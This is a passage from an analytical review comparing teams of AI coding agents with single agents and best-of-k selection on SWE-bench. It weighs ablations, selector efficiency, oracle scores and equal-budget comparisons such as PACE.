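Agyn's 7.2-point lead over GPT-5 is 36 issues. By the noise formula, two equally good systems would differ by that much 1% to 2% of the time, so the gap is probably not all luck, though run-to-run variation may explain part of it. GPT-5 scored 69.0% in a separate run by Vals AI, perhaps at a different reasoning effort. Against that score, Agyn's lead would shrink to 16 issues and no longer be significant if the scores were treated as independent.

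Benkovich writes that the gain over the single GPT-5 agent "comes purely from the team structure." The test can't support that claim because several other things changed along with the number of agents:

- **Model.** Half of the team ran on GPT-5-Codex, and the comparison includes no single agent with that model.
- **Tools.** Besides a command line, which is all that mini-SWE-agent provides, Agyn's agents had a package manager for building their own environments, GitHub tools (including one written for code review), automatic summaries of long histories, and a mechanism that saved very long outputs to a file.
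- **Interruptions.** When a crash or a setup failure stopped a run, Benkovich and Valkov let the team resume from the work already on GitHub. They also told agents to give less weight to automatic checks that had failed for unrelated reasons.
- **Compute.** Neither the paper nor the post reports tokens, steps or dollars, so readers can't tell how much more the four agents used than one.

The baseline scores seem to come from the public leaderboard, as the paper does not describe running the other systems. The OpenHands result casts particular doubt on Benkovich's claim because OpenHands used GPT-5 without Agyn's four roles and came within two issues of the team. OpenHands ran at high reasoning effort, which also uses extra compute. Benkovich counts this in the team's favor, since Agyn needed only medium effort. That would be an advantage if the team were cheaper to run, but this can't be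 determined without cost figures.

Another concern is that the agents may have been able to look up the fixes on GitHub, which they had access to. Each task began from a copy of a public project whose maintainers had fixed the bug years earlier, and Benkovich and Valkov describe no step that prevented such lookups. They give no sign that any agent did this. All the pull requests are public, so other researchers could check.

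Agyn might have scored higher with a different setup. The evaluation ran on a single MacBook Pro, which sometimes ran out of memory, and old dependencies took up the agents' time before they could start on the bug. The agents also tended to do more than the issue asked, such as refactoring nearby code, so some patches differed from the expected solution. The developers had built the system for their own daily work and did not choose its models or prompts for the benchmark, so its score is less likely to come from repeated tuning on these 500 issues.

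### A team and a single agent on the same models

iCAT-AGENT provides a better comparison, because Chen, Ahmad and colleagues kept the base model the same on both sides. Their team consists of the patch editor and validator described above, plus an explorer that searches the repository first if the issue is vague. The single agent in the table is SWE-agent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and mini-SWE-agent for the other models. The last column gives the average cost per issue.

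| Benchmark | Base model | Team | Single agent | Cost, team and single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | MiniMax M2.5 | 79.4% | 75.8% | $0.08 and $0.07 |
| Verified | GPT-5-mini | 64.6% | 56.2% | $0.07 and $0.05 |
| Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.2% | 43.7% | $1.27 and unknown |
| Pro | GPT-5.4, very high effort | 67.4% | 59.1% | $1.49 and unknown |

The paper also counts the issues that only one side resolved, which allows a paired test. With MiniMax M2.5, the team alone resolved 37 issues and the single agent alone resolved 19. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time. With GPT-5-mini the split was 65 to 23, which chance can't plausibly explain. Both comparisons are between single runs, so the 3.6-point gain with MiniMax could easily shrink if the runs were repeated. The gain with GPT-5-mini seems reliable and cost only two cents more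 per issue.

The gains on SWE-bench Pro are larger but harder to interpret, because the single-agent scores come from a public leaderboard that does not give costs and many of the benchmark's tasks are faulty. On both benchmarks, the team also had code-analysis tools that can outline a file, extract one function, trace which functions call which, and find existing tests relevant to an issue. The single agents in mini-SWE-agent had to do this with ordinary commands. The experiment therefore shows that a given model performs better in this harness than in mini-SWE-agent, but the tools may have contributed as much as the roles.

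Chen, Ahmad and colleagues rebuilt the same three roles (explorer, editor and validator) in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with a lead agent coordinating them. On SWE-bench Pro with GPT-5.4, the rebuilt team resolved 61.1% of the 731 issues, 16 more than the single agent, a difference that could be due to chance. The rebuilt team also cost $2.67 per issue, nearly twice as much as iCAT-AGENT. The small gain suggests that dividing the work among these roles is not enough by itself to raise the score much.

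Chen, Ahmad and colleagues conclude that communication made the difference, because their agents exchange short, structured messages while Claude Code's lead agent accumulates the other agents' summaries. They may be right, but they describe copying only the roles into Claude Code, not the code-analysis tools, so the tools could also explain the difference.

Their failure analysis also shows a drawback of having more agents. On a Django issue about renamed models, the editor wrote the correct one-line fix and the validator passed it. Instead of stopping there, the editor made an unrelated change that broke something the validator's tests did not cover. mini-SWE-agent made the one-line fix and resolved the issue.

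### Removing one role at a time

Matthew Hou, a reader, commented under Benkovich's post that most of the value probably comes from a separate pass to check the work, and asked what would happen if Agyn kept the review loop but dropped the distinct roles. Benkovich and Valkov did not run that test. Several other developers have removed parts of their systems and measured the drop, as the table below shows. In *SWE-Debate* (2025), agents debate where and how to fix the bug.

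| System and test set | Full system | Part removed | Score without it | Issues lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIS, 574 issues | 13.94% | Reviewer | 10.63% | 19 |
| MAGIS without human comments | 10.28% | Reviewer | 8.71% | 9 |
| CodeR, 50 Lite issues | 22% | Fault localization | 14% | 4 |
| CodeR, 50 Lite issues | 22% | Team and task plans | 10% | 6 |
| AgentForge, 100 Lite issues | 42% | Critic | 38% | 4 |
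| AgentForge, 100 Lite issues | 42% | Debugger | 31% | 11 |
| AgentForge, 100 Lite issues | 42% | Tester | 28% | 14 |
| AgentForge, 100 Lite issues | 42% | Planner | 19% | 23 |
| SWE-Debate, Verified | 41.4% | Debate | 37.2% | 21 |
| SWE-Debate, Verified | 41.4% | Edit plan | 35.4% | 30 |
| SWE-Debate, Verified | 41.4% | Multiple candidate chains | 31.4% | 50 |

Every removal lowered the score, but this is limited evidence that teams are better. Developers tune a system's prompts with all its parts present, so taking one out tends to lower the score even if a simpler design would have done equally well. Removing a role also removes its model calls. For example, CodeR cost $3.09 per issue on the 50-issue sample with its team and $2.05 without it.

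**Reviewer agents** produced fairly small gains. MAGIS's quality-assurance agent added 3.3 points with the human comments and 1.6 without them. AgentForge resolved four more issues with its critic, too few to be statistically significant in a paired test. That gain is also hard to explain, because in the published algorithm the critic's final verdict can only accept or reject a patch, and rejecting a patch can't raise the score.

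Testers seem to matter more. In AgentForge, the tester writes tests and runs the patch against them, and the debugger uses the error messages to revise the patch up to three times. Removing either agent lowered the score by more than ten points. Similarly, in *SWE-Doctor* (2026), which guides an agent with tests that reproduce the bug, removing either of the two stages lowered the score on SWE-bench Pro by 8 to 10 points with GPT-5.4-mini.

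However, an ordinary single agent also runs code and reacts to the result. The tester helps a lot in AgentForge partly because the coding agent there can't run anything. Adding a tester to a single agent with a command line would probably help less, because that agent already gets this feedback.

Removing the planner had the largest effect in AgentForge, lowering its score by 23 points. But the planner's output determines which agents run and in what order, so removing it reduces the system to one unstructured coding step, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. The 23 points therefore measure the effect of most of the pipeline. Removing SWE-Debate's edit plan lowered its score by six points, which is probably a better indication of what planning adds.

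AgentForge is weak evidence in other ways too. Its full score of 40.0% on Lite with GPT-4o is 26 points above a single agent, but that agent was one model call with no tools and no chance to revise. A second baseline could use tools but had to stop after ten steps. The paper also gives patch rates lower than its resolution rates without defining them, which is impossible if the patch rate is the share of issues with a usable patch. The reported costs per issue, $0.1445 for the team and $0.054 for the single call, don't match the quoted prices, which imply about $0.085 and $0.03, though the team cost nearly three times as much on both sets of figures.

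The evidence on **locators**, the agents or tools that find where to edit, depends on how much the issue already reveals. Faulty localization caused 12 of the 30 AgentForge failures that Kumar and colleagues examined. CodeR solved four fewer of 50 issues without fault localization, again too small a difference to be significant. SWE-Debate's score dropped most when the step that generates several chains for the agents to debate was removed. That step helps when a bug has more than one plausible location, but it does so by adding alternatives to compare, so its benefit may be closer to that of repeated attempts than of a specialist.

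Chen, Ahmad and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, adding a role where their system would normally skip it. They forced the explorer to run first on 120 issues with clear descriptions, half of which the agent team had previously resolved. On the 60 issues from Verified, the number resolved fell from 30 to 27 and costs rose by 18%. On the 60 from Pro, the number resolved stayed at 30 and costs rose by 24%. The drop of three issues means little, since rerunning the unchanged system would also have changed some results, but the explorer clearly was not worth its extra cost on these issues.

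Locators could be more valuable when nobody has described the bug. In *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark in which agents must find the bugs themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in mini-SWE-agent, fixed 2.9% of the bugs, compared with 75.3% when its prompt included the original issue reports. SWE-bench always supplies the report, which removes much of the searching that a researcher agent would do.

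## Experiments with repeated attempts and a selector

TRAE and AgentScope reached their leaderboard scores partly through best-of-*k*, in which a selector picks one of several attempts to submit. One agent can make all the attempts, so the results give an idea of how much extra compute can help without collaboration between agents.

Choosing the patch is the hard part because the selector can't use the hidden tests. It can run the repository's existing tests, which show whether a patch has broken something but usually not whether it has fixed the bug. A model can also write new tests from the issue text, or read the patches and judge them directly. All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, describes a critic model it trained for this purpose in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*. On the Django username bug, one attempt might correct both validators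 and another only one. A test that tries a trailing line break on each validator would tell the two patches apart, but a test of only one validator might not.

Most studies of best-of-*k* report the average score of a single attempt and the score of the selected patches. Many also report the oracle score, which the system would get if its selector picked a correct patch whenever one existed. Other names for it include pass@*k*, coverage and sometimes "best-of-*k*" itself. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), for example, "Best-of-4" means the share of issues that at least one of four attempts resolved. On 45 SWE-bench issues, MiniMax M3 in the OpenCode harness scored 19.4 points higher on that measure than its average across the four attempts. A real system would gain less, because it would have to pick the successful attempt without seeing the test results.

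### Why extra attempts help less than expected

If every attempt succeeded with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds would be

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* gives results that can be compared with the formula. Verdent ran the coding agent it sells with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 random issues from SWE-bench Verified. The agent resolved 82% in one attempt and 88% within three, while the formula predicts 99.4% within three. On the full benchmark, it resolved 76.1% in one attempt and 81.2% within three, while the formula predicts 98.6% within three. The three-attempt results are oracle scores, because Verdent counted an issue as resolved if any attempt passed the hidden tests.

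Two more attempts resolved only six of the 18 sampled issues that the agent failed at first. Each retry succeeded about one time in five, compared with four in five for first attempts, so failures on the same issue are strongly correlated.

The formula is wrong because it treats all issues as equally hard. If issue $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$, the expected oracle score on $n$ issues is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

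For two or more attempts, this is lower than the result of applying the simple formula to the average success rate, unless all issues are equally hard. In the extreme case, an agent that always resolves half of the issues and never resolves the other half scores 50% however many times it tries.

Repeated attempts by the same agent often succeed or fail on the same issues. *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent 16 times on each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, with an average score of 70.9%. The model resolved 209 issues every time and failed 73 every time. Extra attempts could only matter on the other 218, which it resolved about two-thirds of the time on average. If each attempt had an independent 70.9% chance of resolving any issue, 16 attempts would leave practically none unresolved.

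These counts limit how fast the score can rise. Even with a perfect selector, Opus 4.5 would score at most about 81% with two attempts and 84% with three, and it scored 85.4% with all 16. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from the second attempt. Some of the 73 issues it never resolved are probably among the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers found flawed.

The same pattern appears on tasks other than bug fixing. On *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of broader software-engineering work, many models failed all three trials on about half of the tasks. The number of tasks that a model passed in every trial was a third to a half of the number it passed at least once.

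### How much of the possible gain selectors achieve

*CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of selection, describing a system designed to use repeated attempts. A cheap model first reads every Python file in the repository outside the test directories and marks the relevant ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then writes ten patches for each issue, with a test script for every patch, and revises each pair for up to eight rounds using the results of running them.

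On SWE-bench Verified, picking one of the ten patches at random would score 45.8%, and the oracle score was 69.8%. Ehrlich and colleagues tried four selectors:

| Selector | Score |
|---|---|
| The model reads all ten patches and picks one | 52.0% |
| Run all ten test scripts on every patch and pick the one that passes most | 53.0% |
| Keep the three patches that pass most tests, then let the model pick | 55.6% |
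| Keep the same three, and let the model write and run new tests before it picks | 57.4% |

The results suggest that running code and reading it provide different information, since the combination did better than either alone. To compare selectors across studies, it helps to calculate how much of the available gain each one achieved. If $R$ is the score from picking at random, $S$ the selector's score and $O$ the oracle score, that share is

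$$\frac{S-R}{O-R}$$

For the best selector in CodeMonkeys, this is 11.6 points out of 24, or 48%.

Selection also accounted for only 6% of the cost (26 cents per issue), compared with about 60% for writing patches and 19% for writing tests. The whole run cost $2,292, or $4.58 per issue. Based on these figures, a single attempt would have cost a little over $1 per issue, so the full system cost about four times as much and raised the score from 45.8% to 57.4%.

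The gain from repeated attempts depends heavily on the selector. *SWE-World* (2026) compares three trained selectors on SWE-bench Verified, using attempts from the same 32-billion-parameter agent, which scored 55.0% with one attempt. With eight attempts to choose from, two older selectors reached 59.4% and 59.6%, and a new one reached 68.2%. The new selector writes a predicted test report for each patch before scoring it, while the older ones score it directly. The new selector's lead of almost nine points is larger than many of the gains that developers attribute to teams of agents.

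Even strong general-purpose models are mediocre judges of patches. Kim, Yang and colleagues had each model write a short summary of every attempt and then compare the summaries in pairs, voting eight times on each pair, with winners advancing until one remained. When only one attempt in a pair was correct, Opus 4.5 picked it 67% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Its accuracy fell to 56% in the final round, perhaps because the easy comparisons had already been settled. Judging was easier on Terminal-Bench, where Opus 4.5 was right 78% of the time. Kim, Yang and colleagues suggest that command output there gives direct evidence of success, whereas a SWE-bench judge has to predict how hidden tests will treat subtle differences in code. With this selector alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 67.4% to 73.6%. Its oracle score, which assumes perfect selection, was 83.4%, so the selector achieved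 39% of the possible gain.

Trae Agent, the ByteDance system that led the leaderboard in July 2025, uses agents as selectors. Gao (2025), in *How Trae Achieves 68.2% on SWE-bench Verified*, reported that single runs scored between 60.6% and 62.8%, while selecting from five parallel attempts scored 68.2%, a gain of 5.4 to 7.6 points. Six days later, Gao and Tian (2025) reported 70.6% with a selector agent. Trae Research (2025), in *Trae Agent*, argued that selectors that rely only on prompts work poorly with many candidates and fail to take the whole repository into account.

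*Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) describes how Trae's tester agent selects relevant existing tests and its selector agent then ranks the patches. The study's experiments used Trae without repeated attempts because they raise the cost substantially.

### How the score rises with the number of attempts

The clearest published curve of benchmark score against number of candidate patches is an old one, from *Diversity Empowers Intelligence* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024). They collected patches for the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite from ten different agents, and also ran each of three open-source agents ten times. Their selector, DEI, is a language model that explains the issue and the patch, checks for conflicts with other code and scores the patch from 1 to 10. It usually does this ten times per patch, and DEI selects the patch with the highest average. The table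 shows how the benchmark scores changed as they added candidates.

| Patches per issue | Ten different agents: selected | Oracle | Repeated runs of Agentless: selected | Oracle | Repeated runs of Moatless: selected | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 20.3% | 20.3% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 28.7% | 36.3% | 22.0% | 24.7% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| 4 | 34.0% | 45.0% | 22.0% | 29.3% | 24.0% | 28.3% |
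| 8 | 34.7% | 52.7% | 25.7% | 34.0% | 26.3% | 34.7% |
| 10 | 35.7% | 54.3% | 26.0% | 34.7% | 26.3% | 35.3% |

With different agents, the selected score rises to about 35% by the fifth patch and stays there. The oracle score continues to rise, but each doubling of the number of patches adds a little less (9.6 points from one patch to two, 8.7 from two to four and 7.7 from four to eight) and doubles the cost. Ehrlich and colleagues say their earlier work found a similar pattern, in which coverage often grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

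The gap between the two curves also widens, from 7.6 points with two patches to 18.6 with ten. Generating more candidates raises the chance that at least one is correct, but it also adds wrong patches that look plausible.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed number of attempts, different agents are better than repeated runs of one agent. The oracle scores support this, since ten different agents resolved 54.3% of the issues between them and ten runs of one agent resolved 35% to 38%. But the different agents were also better individually, averaging 26.6%, while the repeated agents averaged 16% to 22%. Zhang and colleagues also say that DEI helps more when the candidates come from different agents, but its gain over the average patch was 9.1 points for the ten different agents, 10.3 for the ten runs of Moatless, and only 3.0 for Aider, the third agent they reran. Which agent a developer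 repeats therefore seems to matter as much as whether the agents differ.

A developer can also spend extra compute inside a single attempt. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that raising the limit on an agent's turns from 25 to 150 steadily improved its score, which reached 61.4%. Ehrlich and colleagues varied both the number of attempts and the number of revision rounds per attempt. After the first few rounds, setups that cost about the same had similar oracle scores, however they split the budget. A single longer attempt doesn't need a selector. But a model that wrongly approves its own patch stops before using its remaining rounds, while a new attempt starts without the mistake.

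Repeated attempts also duplicate work, since each one searches the same repository for the same files. *SWE-Replay* (2026) reuses steps from earlier attempts, which cut the cost on SWE-bench Verified by up to 17.4% without lowering the score. This saving is useful but small compared with the cost of making several attempts.

### Mixing different models

Several developers have combined attempts from different models or harnesses in the hope that their mistakes would differ. In the DEI experiments, a committee of four open-source agents scored 34.3% on Lite, against 27.3% for the best single agent in the group. Ehrlich and colleagues pooled the CodeMonkeys patches with those of the top four systems on the Verified leaderboard in January 2025. Their selector scored 66.2%, against 62.8% for the best of the five systems and an oracle score of 80.8%. It achieved only 27% of the available gain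 on the pooled patches, compared with 48% on CodeMonkeys' own patches.

Zencoder, which also sells a coding agent, published a similar result. Four agents with different sets of tools, each running either Claude Sonnet 3.7 or OpenAI's o4-mini, made one attempt each at every issue in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o3 then read the four patches for each issue and chose one. The agents scored between 60.8% and 64.6% alone, the combination scored 70%, and the oracle score was 78.6%.

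Zencoder's best single agent, which was not one of the four, scored 66.6%. The gain over that agent is 3.4 points, or 17 issues. That is about one standard error for the difference between two independent scores, so it could be due to chance, although a paired comparison might show otherwise. Zencoder's post doesn't give the cost of the four runs and the judge, or the score that four attempts by the 66.6% agent would have reached with the same judge. Without that score, it is impossible to tell whether the variety of agents helped or whether any four attempts would have done as well.

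The Polydev result needs more careful interpretation. *Matching Frontier Code Agents with Lightweight Models via Multi-Model Consultation* (Ghanta and Paladugu, 2026) tested a tool that lets a coding agent ask other models for advice when it is unsure. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and could consult GPT-5.2 Codex and Gemini 3 Flash. The paper's headline claim is that Haiku scored 74.6% on SWE-bench Verified, matching Claude Opus 4.5's 74.4% at 62% lower cost per issue.

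The 74.6% counts an issue as solved if either of two runs solved it. One run used Haiku alone, and the other used Haiku with the advisers:

| Setup | Issues resolved | Score | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 323 | 64.6% | $0.12 |
| Haiku with advisers | 333 | 66.6% | $0.16 |
| Either of the two runs | 373 | 74.6% | $0.27 |

Ghanta and Paladugu label the 74.6% as an oracle result in their tables and call it an upper bound. They also write that it is not an oracle with access to the correct patches, because the selection uses only test results. But those results come from the hidden tests that grade the benchmark, which no deployed system could use. The comparison with Opus 4.5 is therefore between the better of two runs, chosen using the hidden tests, and a single run.

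A real selector would score between 65.6%, the average of the two runs, and 74.6%. In the experiments above, most selectors achieved between a fifth and a half of the available gain, which would put Polydev at about 67% to 70%. Polydev would also cost more than $0.27 per issue, because that figure doesn't include a selector. The 62% saving is also uncertain because Ghanta and Paladugu did not run Opus 4.5. They estimated its cost at $0.72 per issue from typical token use on the leaderboard.

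The effect of consultation itself is the ten-issue difference between the first two rows. Fifty issues were resolved only with advisers and 40 only without them. Ghanta and Paladugu calculate that a difference like this would arise by chance 29% of the time. They take the 90 disagreements as a sign that the two setups have complementary strengths, because about 24% of the issues solved by either run were solved by only one. However, two runs of the same agent also disagree. In the DEI data, 34% of the issues solved by either of the first two Aider runs were solved by only one of them, and the figures for Agentless and Moatless were higher. Those agents were much weaker, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but disagreement alone isn't evidence that the advisers contributed anything.

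Ghanta and Paladugu did not run Haiku alone twice and count the issues that either run solved, which they would have needed to do to settle the question. They describe this omission as the most significant gap in their method. They reasoned that a second run would be identical because they had set the temperature to 0, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that scores vary even at that setting.

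Giving the single agent more compute had a larger effect than adding advisers. Increasing Haiku's limit from 100 to 250 turns raised its score from 54.2% to 64.6%, although the lower score comes from only 100 issues. The paper also has some errors in its figures, such as a breakdown by project that adds up to 442 issues but lists 500 in its bottom row.

### Whether these gains count as evidence for teams

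Zhang and colleagues describe DEI as a multi-agent system, and there is a reasonable case for this. A selector that reads other agents' patches, writes tests and rejects bad work does the job of a code reviewer. Human teams also sometimes have several people propose solutions and then choose one. These experiments show that a developer who uses several agents will usually score higher on SWE-bench Verified than one who uses a single agent, by roughly 3 to 13 points.

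These systems are arguably not multi-agent, because the attempts never interact and the gain appears even when a single agent makes all of them. The selector can also be a program that counts passing tests, as in the simplest version of CodeMonkeys, which scored seven points higher than a random pick.

The second view seems more useful for judging teams, because best-of-*k* shows what a developer can get by paying for more attempts. A team of five agents should therefore be compared with the best of five attempts by one agent, not with a single attempt. Few of the developers' tests in the previous section make that comparison. Agyn's 7.2-point lead over a single GPT-5 agent, for example, is about what Trae gained from five attempts and a selector. The experiments provide some evidence that a reviewer agent helps, but it is most useful when there are several patches to compare. Verdent found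 that adding a code-review subagent to its system raised the three-attempt score by only about 0.5 points.

In two newer experiments, attempts use information from other attempts, which is closer to teamwork. Kim, Yang and colleagues added a second round to the method described above. After 16 attempts at an issue, the model picks the four most promising summaries. Another 16 attempts then start from a clean repository with those summaries as notes, and the selector chooses one of the new patches.

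| Base model | One attempt, average | Selected after two rounds | Oracle, first 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.9% | 77.6% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 76.6% | 86.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.4% | 75.6% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.8% | 76.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5 | 61.4% | 69.8% | 79.0% |

Most of this gain doesn't depend on the notes. Sonnet 4.5 had already reached 73.6% through selection alone, so the second round added two points, or ten issues. The notes cut Opus 4.5's steps per attempt from 41 to 14, but they could also mislead the agents. The number of issues on which all 16 Opus 4.5 attempts failed rose from 73 to 94. Measured in steps and excluding judging, the full method used about 22 times as much compute as one attempt. A single run of a newer model, Claude Opus 5, scores higher than any of these systems, with 92.2% in the comparison in *Apodex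 1.1* (2026) and 97.0% in Vals AI's run.

Stronger evidence for teamwork comes from outside SWE-bench. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 12 long optimization tasks, such as speeding up GPU programs and writing formal proofs. Each agent worked for 12 hours and could check its score at any time. They compared running 100 agents separately and keeping the best result with running ten teams of ten, whose members had no roles or manager but could post notes on a shared forum. The teams did better on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their scores were 27% higher on average.

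Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected best of $N$ independent samples is

$$\mu+\sigma a_N, \qquad a_N\approx\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

where $a_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. More samples raise only the second term, and they raise it slowly. Working together raises the mean. On a task about classifying nodes in a graph, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, while teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The exact value of $a_N$ is about 2.5 for 100 samples and 1.5 for ten, so the model predicts a best score of about 82 for 100 separate agents and 92 for ten teams. The best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1 on this task, ten points below the average team of the same size, so the shared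 notes helped beyond what extra attempts could provide.

How far this applies to SWE-bench is uncertain. The optimization tasks award partial credit and let agents see their scores, so they need no selector and agents can immediately use each other's improvements. A SWE-bench issue is pass or fail, the agents can't see the result, and most fixes are a few lines long. Team structure and size also mattered. Teams of ten did worse when they were centralized, with one agent assigning the work. Ten teams of ten scored 8% to 30% higher than a single team of 100 on the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried a team that large.

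## Experiments that give one agent and a team the same budget

Equal-budget comparisons can show whether a team outscores a single agent for any reason beyond using more compute. Researchers have run several on question answering but only a few on software engineering, and those few used small samples and models that are now old.

### Splitting a gain into coordination and compute

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, splits a team's gain over a single pass (one answer from one model call) into two parts. Let $p_A$ be the team's score, $p_G$ the score of a single pass, and $f(B)$ the best score the same model could reach with the team's budget $B$ if no agent read another's work. Then

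$$p_A-p_G=[p_A-f(B)]+[f(B)-p_G]$$

The first bracket is the coordination effect, which is what the team adds beyond the best that separate work could achieve with the same budget. The second is the compute effect, which is what the budget would have added anyway. The equation always holds because $f(B)$ cancels out. Finding $f(B)$ is hard because it would require trying every way to use the budget, so researchers instead use something they can measure, usually a majority vote among separate answers.

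PACE works through an example from *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), which tested debating agents on 14 combinations of model and benchmark, mostly reasoning and knowledge questions. A single run averaged 67.0%, a vote among five separate answers 74.7%, and a two-round debate among five agents 71.5%. Someone who saw only the first and last figures would credit the debate with a gain of 4.5 points. But the vote alone gained 7.6 points, and the debate then lost 3.1 of them. (These differences come from the unrounded scores.)

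The vote used the debaters' first answers, written before they had read each other's, so it used less compute than the full debate. Using the rest of the debate's budget for more answers could only raise $f(B)$, so the coordination effect in this example is at most −3.1 points.

The number of agents is a poor guide to what a debate costs. Suppose a single answer takes $c$ tokens of prompt and $\ell$ tokens of output. When $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, they write $KT$ answers, and from the second round on, each agent also reads the $K-1$ messages that the others wrote in the previous round. Dividing the total by the cost of one answer gives the number of separate answers that the same tokens would buy:

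$$k=KT+(T-1)K(K-1)r,\qquad r=\frac{\ell}{c+\ell}$$

Five agents debating for three rounds use as many tokens as $15+40r$ single answers, where $r$ is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. If $r=0.5$, that is 35 answers, so the debate should be compared with a vote among 35 answers, not five. If every agent rereads all earlier messages instead of only the last round's, the total rises to 52.5 answers.

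This formula assumes that every message is as long as an answer, which is rarely true of coding teams. A reviewer that reads a five-line patch adds few tokens, while a subagent that explores the repository from scratch may use as many as a whole attempt. Developers therefore have to measure a coding team's token use rather than calculate it from the formula.

The comparison is also harder to define for code because two correct patches rarely match word for word. A program therefore can't count votes among them, and a model often has to read the candidates and choose one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts that reading as communication and treats a model that reads *k* separate answers as the smallest team. For free-form output such as code, PACE recommends comparing larger teams with this smallest one at equal tokens, which amounts to a comparison with best-of-*k*.

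### What an unequal comparison can still show

Budgets rarely match exactly, because a comparison can involve at least six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, separate attempts and tool calls. Under PACE's rule, the team gained nothing from coordination at a given budget if a single agent used no more of a resource than the team and scored at least as well. The team gained only if the single agent used at least as much of the resource and scored lower. Any other result is inconclusive.

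iCAT-AGENT's lead over mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5-mini falls into the open category, because the team spent two cents more per issue and nobody tested what the single agent would have done with them.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an equal-token experiment on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, with the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. Five agents debating for three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1% and used 13,982. The uncertainty range for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favor of the vote to 3.5 points in favor of debate, so the experiment rules out a large benefit from debate but not a small one.

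In another version, each agent received messages about unrelated questions instead of its peers' messages. The score fell only to 55.0%, so the content of the debate seems to have mattered little. But the experiment tested only one small model on exam questions, and a stronger model might make better use of what other agents write.

### Equal thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning before it answers. They tested models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini families on two sets of questions that require combining several facts, using five team layouts, including debate and splitting the question into parts. The single agent matched or beat the teams unless something had degraded its ability to use its context.

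The gaps between teams and single agents were small. PACE counted 96 comparisons, in which teams trailed by 0.7 points on average and led in 32. Teams tended to do better when the budget was only 100 thinking tokens, but that limit cuts reasoning short for both teams and single agents, so those results mean little.

Tran and Kiela explain their finding with the data processing inequality, a result from information theory which implies that a message can't contain more information about the answer than its sender had, and may contain less. With the same total amount of thinking, one agent that keeps all its reasoning should therefore do at least as well as several agents that pass parts of it to each other.

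The argument depends on the single agent using its whole history well, and the agent might not do so on SWE-bench, where histories grow long. Thinking tokens are also only a small part of the tokens a coding agent uses, so two systems with equal thinking budgets could use very different amounts of compute.

### A controlled test on SWE-bench

Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, compared a single agent with the four team layouts described earlier (independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid) on six benchmarks, including SWE-bench. They tested 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the study in 2026 under the title *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

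Every layout had the same tools and task instructions. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each model attempted 20 tasks with each layout. The study reports eight models on these benchmarks in its text but lists nine in its full results, and the published averages match nine. The table shows the total number of tasks the nine models solved, out of 180 attempts per layout.

| Layout | SWE-bench Verified | Solved | Terminal-Bench | Solved |
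|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52.2% | 94 | 34.4% | 62 |
| Hybrid | 51.1% | 92 | 29.4% | 53 |
| Centralized | 50.6% | 91 | 27.8% | 50 |
| Decentralized | 49.4% | 89 | 32.2% | 58 |
| Independent | 44.4% | 80 | 35.0% | 63 |

No team layout beat the single agent on SWE-bench, but the differences are small. The hybrid team solved two fewer issues in 180 attempts. Even the independent layout, which solved 14 fewer, was only about 1.5 standard errors behind if the scores are treated as independent. The nine models attempted the same 20 issues, so the 180 attempts contain less information than 180 different issues would. The averages are good evidence against a large benefit from teams on these issues, but weak evidence that teams do harm.

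The results for individual models are each very uncertain. GPT-5's single-agent score of 65%, for example, has an interval from 45% to 85%.

| Base model, SWE-bench Verified | Single agent | Average of four teams | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 5% | 31.3% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15% | 30.0% | 40% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 43.8% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 38.8% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 60.0% | 70% |
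| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 52.5% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% | 45.0% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 66.3% | 70% |
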